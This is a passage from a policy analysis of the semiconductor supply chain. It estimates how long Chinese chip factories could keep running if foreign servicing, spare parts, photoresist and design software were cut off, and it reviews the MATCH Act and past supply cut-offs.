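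A factory could take over most of the servicing labour. The light source and optics would be harder to maintain, because they depend on parts that few companies can make. Etchers matter less because, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require.

### Who still services Chinese machines

American toolmakers have had to stay out of China's advanced factories since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have not. ChinaTalk reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even when they would no longer allow the sale of the same machines.

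The Dutch government can stop this servicing. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece by amuse on X, recounts that the Dutch took over licensing of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington in September 2024. ASML also needs Dutch licences to send spare parts and software updates for controlled machines. So far the government has used this power to supervise servicing rather than end it.

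Some upkeep takes place outside this system. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML scanners using parts from the secondary market and engineers from other companies. The upgraded machines worked well enough to keep producing 7-nanometre phone and AI chips.

### Would the machines stop within a year?

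The boldest claim for cutting off service is that all of China's advanced machines would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk repeats this claim but attributes it only to "some experts" and gives no names, failure rates or figures for stocks of spare parts. Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* reports that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expect the American MATCH bill to make it almost impossible to maintain installed equipment, but they do not say how soon production would fall.

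The main argument for the opposite view is that if Tokyo Electron and ASML left China, factories there could hire the people who service their machines at higher pay. According to ChinaTalk, both companies hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often use Chinese subcontractors. Some ASML specialists come from the Netherlands and would go home. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, but says Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources and that unauthorised parts makers are common in the industry.

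A lithography veteran who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna, the state-owned company now building Chinese scanners. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study the data stored on them.

Neither side has published figures on how often the machines fail. The *Financial Times* report is the closest to direct evidence, and it supports the sceptics, even though the House committee uses it to argue for a ban. If outsiders can upgrade an ASML scanner, they can probably maintain one. But those outsiders worked while ASML was still supporting many Chinese customers, and some of their parts may have come from ASML's suppliers. The report does not show that they could manage without foreign parts.

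### What happened when suppliers left before

The case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, is better evidence about starting a factory without help than about predictions that a running one would quickly collapse. The United States put Jinhua on the Entity List at the end of October 2018, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. Its Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, also suspended its work. Jinhua's new factory was still setting up its machines and processes for volume production of DRAM, and that production did not follow.

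YMTC, which makes flash memory, and SMIC were already running factories when the American rules of October 2022 took effect. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials pulled staff out of YMTC within about a week. YMTC still kept producing its 232-layer memory and later brought out a newer generation. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC's revenue fell from $7.3 billion in 2022 to $6.3 billion in 2023, during an industry-wide slump, then rose to $8.0 billion in 2024.

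Those results make a collapse within a year seem unlikely, at least for the etching, deposition and measuring machines that American companies make. They provide little evidence about scanners, because ASML kept servicing its machines. American companies could also keep servicing many of SMIC's older production lines.

Russian airlines lost more when Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in March 2022. The airlines stripped some aircraft to repair others and bought parts through third countries. Their passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, partly because so many foreign routes had closed, but returned to about 111 million in 2024. Yet Russian newspapers reported in 2024 that about half of the country's Airbus A320neo-family jets were out of service, largely because nobody in Russia could overhaul their engines. A fleet can therefore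 keep operating through a general shortage of parts but still lose machines because it cannot replace one module.

The comparison probably makes China's position look better than it is. Airlines all over the world fly the same aircraft, so there are many places to find a used part. Immersion scanners are much rarer, which makes used parts for them harder to find.

### How fast a fleet would shrink

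Suppose a factory loses a share q of its working scanners every quarter, after making all the repairs it can. After n quarters, a share (1 − q)ⁿ of the original scanners still works.

| Lost each quarter | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| 50% | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

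The factory would have to lose about half of its remaining scanners every quarter for nearly all of them to be out of use within a year. That rate seems far too high for random breakdowns, especially if engineers can take parts from broken scanners. If each scrapped scanner provides parts to repair c others, the net loss is the failure rate divided by (1 + c). With a failure rate of 20 percent a quarter and parts for three repairs from each scrapped scanner, the factory loses only 5 percent a quarter. After two years it still has 66 percent of its scanners, compared with 17 percent if it couldn't reuse parts.

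Laser chambers are different because they all wear out on roughly the same schedule, so a dead scanner's chambers are often worn too. A factory might have 50 scanners, chambers that last six months and enough spares for another six months. If it could get no more chambers, it would run normally for six months and then lose scanners steadily until the last one stopped at the end of the year. This matches the unnamed experts' prediction, so their claim is plausible, but only if China can't get replacement modules from anyone.

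Even then, AI chip production could continue longer than the rest of the factory's output, because the government could shut down most of the scanners and save the chambers for AI chips. In this example, the spares provide 300 scanner-months of work and the half-worn chambers already in the machines provide another 150, for a total of 450. With the poor process described earlier, making Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e takes about 22 scanners, so the chambers would last 20 months. The moderate process needs only four scanners, and the chambers would last more than nine years. With the insiders' yield of 40 percent and the poor process's 120 exposures per wafer, SMIC would need about nine scanners and could run them for around four years.

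SMIC could also get chambers from other Chinese factories, since Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in the country. The memory for these chips adds little to the total, because CXMT would need only three or four scanners to process 30,000 HBM wafers a month, assuming, as before, ten immersion exposures per DRAM wafer.

These figures assume that light sources are the only shortage. A production line needs dozens of kinds of machine, and whichever kind is scarcest limits its output. A factory with 50 scanners may have only a few of some specialised measuring tool, so losing a couple of those tools could cut output more than losing ten scanners.

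China would also become more vulnerable as it made more AI chips, because it would have fewer machines in reserve. Making five million H100e a year with the moderate process would take 20 scanners, and the same stock of chambers would last 22 months instead of nine years.

### Restarting a halted fleet

A supplier can offer to restore service as a reward only if the stopped machines can run again. An intact scanner probably can, although ChinaTalk writes that once the tools go down they won't run again. If the factory keeps the scanner clean and at a steady temperature, ASML's engineers could fit new chambers, recalibrate it and have it printing again, though this might take weeks or months.

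A scanner that engineers have stripped for parts would need new components from ASML, and its accuracy would depend on how carefully they had taken it apart. If Aishengna dismantled some machines to copy them, as Lithos Graphein expects, those machines would be permanently lost.

The offer to restore service is therefore most valuable in the first months, while most of the stopped machines are still intact. A government would want to keep them intact if it expected a quick settlement, but if it expected a long cut-off, it would start stripping them for parts at once, and each stripped machine would reduce what it could gain from a later agreement.

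### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon impose a standing ban on the remaining servicing. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill would direct American officials to persuade allied governments to refuse licences for servicing machines at "covered facilities" in China. If an ally had not done so within 150 days of enactment, officials would have to impose the ban themselves through American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

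The bill's covered facilities include plants that make advanced chips and plants belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong or Chinese toolmakers. Existing factories that foreign companies own and run in China are generally exempt. The bill defines servicing as any in-person or remote help, including calibration, repairs, software updates, training and maintenance advice. It also applies to parts, but ChinaTalk finds the wording too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for a machine that ASML may not service.

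The April bill would set a policy of refusing licences to service immersion scanners anywhere in China, except at the exempt foreign-owned plants. This would affect factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances as well as advanced factories.

Lawmakers soon began to weaken the servicing ban. On 16 April the sponsors circulated a revision that softened the automatic presumption against service licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 that month. In June, Baumgartner offered a version of it as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The Senate's version is stricter (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

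| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Service at listed Chinese plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required, no stated policy of refusal |
| Senate proposal | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |

The June amendment requires officials to certify that they and their allies review service licences "under the same standard". This could mean either the same standard as each other or the presumption of refusal that the preceding clause applies to exports.

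The sponsors have tried to attach the Act to the defence bill because that bill almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks' office, relayed a report that the Senate's managers would include the Act in their amendment. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

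Support grew in the autumn. On 12 November, three House committee chairmen jointly called for the Act's inclusion, and a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead Senate sponsor, told Zhang that she expected it to be included. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, which strengthened the case for tighter controls. Two days later, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports.

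The outcome was still open in early December. The White House had reportedly asked for a narrower Act that would spare equipment for older chips, and the Dutch government was lobbying against the whole bill. Leaders also have a recent precedent for dropping such measures, since the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips, was dropped from the final defence bill a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which, according to the same article, gives Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms now.

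ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost immutable once Congress has passed them. Yet both House texts would expire after five years.

### Using service as a penalty

Unlike HBM makers, ASML and Tokyo Electron still serve Chinese factories, so the Dutch and Japanese governments can threaten to end that service if China breaks a compute limit. The American government has little service left to cut off at the advanced factories, since American toolmakers withdrew from them in 2022.

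The strict April version of the MATCH Act would cut off servicing, so Washington could no longer use the threat of a cutoff to enforce a compute limit. The bill lets Washington lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally adopts matching ones. It has no similar provision for China, so China could not regain service by accepting or obeying a limit. The June amendment would be more useful for enforcement if officials read it as leaving them free to grant licences, because they could approve service a few months at a time and stop if China exceeded its limit.

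amuse on X makes a related argument about negotiating with the Dutch. It imagines the Dutch prime minister offering to stop servicing the most capable scanners at several advanced plants at once, in return for keeping case-by-case licences for older factories. A president might prefer that to a wider ban that took longer to work, but the Act might not let him accept it. The article is an attack on the bill and should be read as one, though its point about flexibility also holds for a bargain with China.

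Cutting off the most important spare part, the laser chamber, may not require Dutch consent. Washington has direct authority over anything Cymer exports from the United States. If it blocked Cymer's chambers and Japan blocked Gigaphoton's, ASML's engineers could keep visiting Chinese factories but would have no foreign chambers to install.

Service visits could also help inspectors. An engineer who looks after a scanner can see how much it runs, and each order for chambers gives a rough count of the pulses it has fired. American officials have much poorer access. Their visits to check on equipment need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort, according to a letter from House members quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. If ASML left, inspectors enforcing an agreement would lose one of their better sources of information about Chinese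 production.

### Buffer, replacement time and window

How long SMIC could sustain Huawei's 2026 output depends on how tight the cut-off is and how well SMIC uses its scanners. With six months of spare chambers and no new foreign ones, SMIC could sustain it for about 20 months with the poor process, which needs 22 scanners, or for about four years if nine are enough. If smugglers and independent parts makers kept scanner losses to 5 percent a quarter, a fleet of 50 would take four years to shrink to 22.

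Replacement might take about a year if third-party parts and Chinese light sources work well. If Chinese companies have to develop reliable light sources and learn to repair lenses and stages, three to four years seems more likely. These are guesses. It is uncertain whether a Chinese laser would run an ASML scanner accurately enough for multi-patterning. The delays in Japanese parts for Aishengna's own scanners also suggest that China can't yet make everything it needs.

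Assuming the poor process, a tight cut-off would therefore leave a window of about 16 to 28 months. China would lose 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e if production stopped completely for that long, or about half that if replacement parts arrived gradually. With the nine-scanner estimate or a leaky cut-off, there would probably be no window for AI chips at the 2026 level of output.

Warning time matters a great deal because factories can use it to stockpile parts. The MATCH Act would give China five to ten months' notice after enactment, and Chinese factories have known about the bill since April 2026. If SMIC bought chambers at twice its normal rate for eight months, it would add 400 scanner-months to its stock. That would raise the buffer with the poor process from 20 months to 39 and shrink the window to nine months at most.

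The threat to stop service would matter more for enforcing a relative limit if China's output approached 5 million H100e a year, about 5 percent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. Even the moderate process would then have a buffer of only 22 months, unless domestic parts had caught up. As with cutting off HBM and new scanners, stopping service would not directly help enforce an absolute limit near the size of today's largest training runs.

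The threat might still deter Beijing because a cut-off could harm its other industries. To protect AI chip production, the government would have to take scanners and parts from factories that make phone processors, memory and car chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, according to the Hindustan Times, so a cut-off that covered those factories would be expensive for China and its foreign customers.

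Suppliers could make the threat much stronger by keeping stocks small before any dispute. Under an agreement, they could deliver new chambers only in exchange for worn ones, and inspectors could check that factories held no spares. The 50 scanners would then have only the 150 scanner-months left in their installed chambers. SMIC could keep up Huawei's 2026 output for about seven months with the poor process, or 17 months with the nine-scanner estimate. If replacement took three to four years, even the 17-month supply would run out about a year and a half to two and a half years before replacements were ready.

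## Foreign parts and chemicals inside domestic toolmaking and production

A Chinese factory that can no longer maintain a foreign machine may be able to replace it with a Chinese one. But the new machine may contain foreign parts, and the factory still needs imported chemicals to run it. In KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst, compares China's toolmakers to the makers of the C919, an airliner that China assembles with American and European parts.

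### Inside a Chinese machine

An etcher is a vacuum chamber surrounded by equipment that controls what happens inside it. Toolmakers buy much of this equipment from specialist suppliers, as SEMI's *Critical Subsystems* explains, and some of those suppliers have few competitors. Deposition machines use most of the same parts, but scanners need very different ones.

| Subsystem | What it does | Leading foreign suppliers | Uses outside chipmaking |
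|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum valves | Seal the chamber and control its pressure | VAT (Switzerland) | Solar panels, displays, research |
| Vacuum pumps | Empty the chamber | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan), Pfeiffer (Germany) | Solar panels, coatings, drugs |
| Flow sensors and controllers | Measure and regulate the gas | Horiba (Japan), MKS (US) | Solar panels, chemicals |
| Radio-frequency generators | Turn the gas into plasma | MKS and Advanced Energy (US), Daihen (Japan) | Solar panels, displays, glass coating |
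| Lasers for scanners | Produce the light | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) | Few |
| Projection lenses | Print the pattern | Zeiss (Germany), Nikon (Japan) | Few |
| Stages and position sensors | Move the wafer and track it to within nanometres | ASML's suppliers, Zygo (US) | Few at this accuracy |

VAT has 75 percent of the market for chipmaking vacuum valves, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*. This is an unsigned online book, so the figure is only a rough guide.

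Chinese companies supply some of the parts that are hardest to make for the domestic immersion scanner that SMIC has been testing. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, lists a laser from Keyi Hongyuan and a wafer stage from Huazhuo Jingke, along with domestic work on the optics and position gratings. Some reports give a very high percentage for the scanner's Chinese content, but *Innovation under Pressure* warns that the figure depends on the definition and that no company disclosure confirms it. A scanner could be 95 percent Chinese by number of parts and still be useless without an imported lens. Japanese parts delayed Aishengna's scanners this year, which suggests that some foreign content still matters.

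There seems to be no reliable public figure for the domestic content of Chinese etchers and deposition machines. GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026) relays a Chinese broker's view that China still makes a fairly low share of the key components. Yet an executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that every foreign tool, material and component has a Chinese version, though the Chinese versions may be less durable and reliable. Both may be right, since a factory has good reason to avoid an unproven part. If a generator's power drifts, the etcher cuts too deep or too shallow, and one ruined batch of wafers can cost more than the part.

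The United States has already tried to cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts. American companies could generally sell them components until October 2022, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In December 2024, Washington added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including the toolmakers Naura and Piotech, according to TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024). TrendForce noted that the additions left out AMEC, China's other leading maker of etchers alongside Naura.

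Naura told Yicai that it expected a relatively small effect. It had an obvious incentive to say so, but its sales support the claim. Its revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, and both Naura and Piotech had record revenue in 2025.

Naura could have switched from an American generator to a Japanese one, or used parts it had in stock, instead of replacing American parts with Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Congress that Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of these subsystems and that machines often accept parts from competing vendors. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, adds that allied governments restrict few components. The American ban shows that one supplier country can achieve little alone, but the United States, Japan and Europe have not yet tried a joint ban.

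### What the localisation figures count

Published figures for China's progress in replacing foreign machines range from under 10 percent to over 60 percent, partly because they measure different things. CSIS found that Chinese companies received 9.6 percent of the money that customers in China spent on equipment in 2023. The brokerage Bernstein put their share at 15 percent. The China Semiconductor Industry Association reported a rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). That figure describes equipment "used in China", which could mean the value of new purchases, the number of machines or something else. Part of the apparent jump since 2023 may therefore come from a change of method.

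CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, breaks down sales by type of machine. It uses revenue that companies reported to TechInsights, and it measures shares of the world market rather than the Chinese one.

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Leading country |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | United States, 86% |
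| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | United States, 78% |
| Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% | Not given |
| Lithography for older chips (i-line) | 4% | Not given |

These shares understate how much Chinese factories use Chinese machines. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market and 9.6 percent of China's, which implies that China bought about a third of the world's equipment. If China also bought about a third of the world's etchers in 2024, and Chinese companies sold nearly all of theirs at home, they supplied about a third of the etchers that China bought. The industry association's figure of over 40 percent for etching and deposition in 2025 is therefore plausible.

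By the same calculation, China makes less than 3 percent of the atomic layer deposition machines it buys. These machines build a film one layer of atoms at a time, and factories commonly use them to coat the sides of printed lines in multi-patterning. China is therefore weak in a step that its best chips need, despite its high average for deposition. Foreign companies such as ASM in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron lead this market. But CSET's data leaves out machines that a conglomerate makes for its own use, which could include some of Huawei's.

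The gap is also wide in inspection and measurement. Inspection machines look for defects, while measuring machines check the width and alignment of the patterns. California's KLA has more than half of the world market. McGuire puts the American and allied share at 100%, which is too high because China's Skyverse also sells such machines. But Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) and Financial News still single out advanced measurement as a Chinese weakness. A factory with poor inspection finds its mistakes late and improves its yield slowly. American rules already keep KLA out of SMIC's advanced factories, so the remaining leverage lies mostly with Japanese companies such as Hitachi High-Tech.

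Other figures describe a single factory or a plan. Catenaa's *China surpasses targets in domestic semiconductor equipment production* says Naura supplies over 60 percent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. AMEC hopes to offer more than 60 percent of the types of high-end chipmaking equipment within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), but factories may not buy the machines it offers. TrendForce (2026) describes Beijing's reported target of 70 percent domestic equipment by 2027, which covers only older manufacturing processes.

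A factory's least capable machine also limits the chips it can make. McGuire estimates that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that the third factory of the flash-memory maker YMTC will use only domestic tools. Flash memory depends heavily on etching, where China is strong, but the claim is hard to believe unless it excludes lithography tools.

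None of these figures excludes the foreign parts inside Chinese machines. If a third of a factory's equipment were Chinese and half the value of each machine came from imported parts, only a sixth of the equipment's value would be Chinese.

### Materials that a factory uses up

Photoresist probably gives suppliers more leverage than any other material. SMIC needs resist for 193-nanometre immersion scanners, and most of it comes from Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. Defense One's *China’s chip chokepoints* stresses Japan's dominance in resists for EUV light, which SMIC does not use. Chinese companies make simpler resists and are trying to move up. In May 2026, sources at Chinese chipmakers spoke of "significant progress", according to Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*. That article appeared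 in a state newspaper and discusses the potential for production, so it is weak evidence of how much usable resist China makes.

Resist is a mixture of a polymer, a solvent and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. The ingredients slowly react in the bottle, so particles form and the width of the printed lines starts to drift. Makers typically guarantee a resist for six months to a year if the customer keeps it cold.

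This shelf life limits the buffer however much resist a country buys. A government also couldn't make the whole industry's stock last several years by saving it for AI chips, because if a resist lasts nine months, even the newest bottles expire by then. A factory can test old resist and keep using it, but with some loss of yield.

China could instead stockpile the ingredients, since dry polymer probably keeps longer than finished resist. But Chinese resist makers also import many of their polymers from Japan, so making resist at home can again shift the dependency from resist to its ingredients.

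The quantities of resist are small. If each coating takes an assumed two millilitres and every exposure needs this kind of resist, Huawei's estimated 2026 output would need about 8,000 litres a year with the moderate process described earlier, which takes about 68,000 wafers with 60 exposures each. The poor process would need 49,000 litres, which would still fit in a few refrigerated shipping containers.

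Mask blanks are the coated quartz plates on which a mask maker writes the pattern for each layer of a chip. Japan's Hoya and Shin-Etsu are among the main suppliers. One mask can print thousands of wafers, so the number of blanks a factory needs depends mainly on how many chip designs it makes. A chip with 60 exposures needs about 60 masks, so five sets would take only about 300 blanks. Some blanks come with a resist coating that ages, but mask makers can coat bare plates themselves. China could therefore store enough blanks for several years of its main AI chips, and cutting off the supply would mostly delay new designs. China would still need mask makers good enough to use the blanks. Qingyi, a Chinese mask maker, describes its 28-nanometre masks as still in development, though SMIC has its own mask shop.

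Factories also use large amounts of extremely pure acids, solvents and gases, because a few metal atoms per trillion can spoil a transistor. One of the most important is hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers. China is well placed to make it because it mines more than half of the world's fluorspar, the mineral used to produce it. China has difficulty purifying hydrogen fluoride, but this is easier to learn than making a new resist.

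### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea. South Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan denied retaliating and said it was concerned about how South Korea handled sensitive goods.

The controls covered hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens), and some photoresists, mainly those for EUV. They left out the older resists that South Korea's memory makers used most. Japan did not ban these exports, but exporters now had to apply for a licence for each contract and could wait about 90 days for an answer. Previously, one licence could cover many shipments over three years.

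Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell immediately, from about 2,900 tonnes in June to under 500 in July and none in August. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August and some hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of that month, but no liquid hydrogen fluoride for chipmakers until November.

Yet neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping a production line for lack of these materials. Their profits fell sharply in 2019, but mainly because memory prices had collapsed. The companies drew on their stockpiles, reduced waste and tested hydrogen fluoride from South Korean and other suppliers. By early 2020, the South Korean company Soulbrain could make large quantities of the liquid form at very high purity, and SK Materials began mass production of the gas form that June.

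South Korean trade figures show how differently the three materials fared.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | About 42% | About 8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 45% | About 33% |
| Photoresist | About 93% | About 77% |

Even the fall in photoresist imports from Japan overstates South Korea's shift away from Japanese suppliers, because some of the new imports came from a Belgian joint venture of Japan's JSR. Samsung reportedly started using a South Korean EUV photoresist in production only in late 2022. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a meeting between the two countries' leaders, South Korea had largely stopped buying Japanese hydrogen fluoride but still depended on Japanese photoresist.

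The enforcement window for hydrogen fluoride was zero, because South Korea's chipmakers went about four months without new Japanese supplies of the liquid and covered the gap with their stocks and other suppliers. The case doesn't show how long a factory could run without photoresist, since Japan restricted only certain types and soon approved shipments. But it suggests that replacing resist takes more than three years, even for a rich country with some of the world's best chipmakers. South Korea was under less pressure than China would be, though, because it could still buy from Japan and could buy freely from American and European companies, which might join a cut-off aimed at China.

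### Controlling small parts

Officials can track lithography machines because they are few and enormous, but vacuum valves are harder to track. A toolmaker can order a valve for a solar-panel machine and install it in an etcher instead. Naura makes both kinds of equipment, and industry sources told CSIS that its solar and battery businesses bring in about 18 percent of its revenue. Parts also move between machines after delivery. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies take consumable parts from one piece of equipment to repair others.

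Allied rules do not cover most such parts. McGuire says they cover only components "specially designed" for machines that the allies restrict throughout China, which leaves out a pump that works equally well in an etcher and a display factory. He proposes using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop allied components from reaching any Chinese toolmaker. Washington could probably justify this legally, since nearly every modern subsystem contains chips made with American technology. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) suggests another legal route, controlling foreign equipment with any American content, but warns of serious diplomatic damage. Neither method would let officials trace a valve after a distributor sells it.

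Detecting smuggling often depends on a buyer making a suspicious request. In a 2024 case reported by Defense One, two buyers in Chicago ordered a machine from a Californian manufacturer for cutting wafers into chips, and asked it to leave the final destination, a sanctioned company in Chengdu, off the export papers. That request raised suspicion, and prosecutors charged both buyers, though one escaped to China. A distributor that sells hundreds of valves a week might never receive such a request.

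Smugglers would also need to divert only a small share of the market. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese toolmakers build 5,000 chambers a year with two advanced valves each, and the world's suppliers sell 500,000 such valves. Diverting 2 percent of the valves would equip every chamber, and equipment for AI chips would need only a fraction of those.

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends countrywide controls that include components and consumables. A group of lawmakers urged narrower controls in 2026, covering all the machines and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously", according to India Weekly. This test is sensible because it targets the parts that China would take longest to replace. But officials would have to know which Chinese parts work well, and toolmakers have little reason to tell them.

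Controls are more realistic for parts that have few makers and no common use outside chipmaking, such as scanner lasers and lenses. The supplier usually knows who owns each machine and often helps install the part. Photoresist falls in between. It is easy to carry, but only a few companies make the right kind, each batch has a number, and a factory adjusts its process to a particular product. A smuggler would need to get the same resist every month and keep it cold. Japan would probably have to restrict sales to every Chinese factory with immersion scanners, because SMIC could otherwise get its resist from a neighbouring factory that makes car chips.

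### Buffer, replacement time and window

Losing subsystems slows the construction of new machines, while losing photoresist stops the machines a factory already has. A subsystem cut-off therefore takes much longer to reduce chip output. If Chinese toolmakers hold six months' to a year's worth of parts, and a new machine needs about another year to start adding to chip output, the cut-off would have no effect on output for one and a half to two years.

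Replacing the parts might take two to four years. The Machine Behind AI says a leading factory needs that long to approve a new tool. A new part should need less testing than a new machine, but China would first have to develop some of the parts. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that Japan, Europe and the United States enforce the cut-off together and that there is little smuggling.

| Input | Buffer | Replacement time | Window |
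|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystems for etching and deposition | 1.5–2 years | 2–4 years | 0–2.5 years |
| Immersion photoresist | 6–12 months | 2–3 years | 1–2.5 years |
| Mask blanks | 2 years or more | 2–4 years | 0–2 years |
| High-purity hydrogen fluoride | A few months | Under a year | Little or none |

China would need less time to replace imported photoresist than South Korea's experience suggests, because it needs an older type, has worked on it for years and would accept a worse product in an emergency. If Chinese resist is nearly ready, replacement could take much less than a year.

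For subsystems, the window is likely to be near zero in practice. Smuggling is easy, and a ban on them would fail if Japan or a few European suppliers didn't join. If a ban did work, it would probably do the most damage by limiting memory production. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that CXMT has had no access to American equipment since January 2025, so it relies more on Chinese toolmakers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output should grow by about 80 percent in 2028, to just under 1 million H100e. Delaying that growth by a year would reduce its output by about 440,000 H100e. A cut-off at the end of 2026 would come too late to affect most of 2028, and CXMT could reduce the loss by moving existing DRAM capacity to HBM.

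Cutting off photoresist could have a larger effect. If SMIC makes all the dies for Huawei's output of 880,000 H100e a year, stopping production throughout the window would reduce output by 0.9 to 2.2 million H100e. The loss would be about half that if Chinese resist became available gradually, and smaller still if smugglers brought in a few thousand litres. Beijing would feel this penalty sooner than a ban on new scanners, because production would stop within a year of the breach.

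Japan still sells resist to China, so it could shorten the buffer in advance by agreeing with Beijing to send only bottles with three months of guaranteed life left. SMIC might hide extra bottles from inspectors, but they would expire on the same schedule. The buffer would then be about three months, plus any time SMIC could gain by using expired resist. The window would grow to between 21 and 33 months.

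## Chip design software

Chipmakers need design software only to design a new chip or change an existing one, whereas their factories need photoresist every day. American companies dominate the market for this software, and in 2025 the US government stopped them from selling it to China for about six weeks.

### From code to masks

Engineers first write code that specifies what each part of a chip does on every tick of the chip's clock. They simulate the code to find mistakes, a step called verification. Logic synthesis software then converts the code into a network of logic gates, using a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells.

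Placement software gives each cell a position on the die, and routing software draws the wires between the cells. Connected cells should be close together because a wire's resistance and capacitance both increase with its length, and its delay depends on their product. Doubling the length of a plain wire therefore roughly quadruples its delay.

Once the layout exists, engineers extract the resistance and capacitance of every wire and add up the delays along each path. On a chip running at 2 gigahertz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to arrive, and one slow path can force the whole chip to run slower. Engineers also check for places where the voltage drops too far when many cells switch at once. Then, in physical verification, they compare the layout with the intended circuit and with the foundry's rules, such as the smallest allowed gap between two wires. Engineers call the last round of these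 checks sign-off.

The foundry still has to turn the layout into masks. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so corners print rounded and thin lines print too thin. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* explains that optical proximity correction distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate. With multi-patterning, software also has to split a single layer across several masks.

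Chip design software depends on a process design kit from the foundry. The kit contains electrical models of the foundry's transistors, its layout rules, and files that let particular programs apply those rules. Foreign governments can't withhold the kit for an SMIC process, because SMIC writes it. But a Chinese design program is of little use for SMIC chips until SMIC has made and tested a version of the kit for that program.

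Design companies also license finished blocks of circuitry, known as IP, for common jobs such as connecting a processor to its memory. The industry sold $2.1 billion of these blocks in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $777 million of software for physical design and verification, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026).

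### The three suppliers

Designers used software from Synopsys or Cadence, both American companies, for almost every chip in use today, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The third large supplier, Siemens EDA, has a German parent but grew out of an American company, Mentor Graphics. Synopsys had 31 percent of the world market, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens 13 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* (May 2026).

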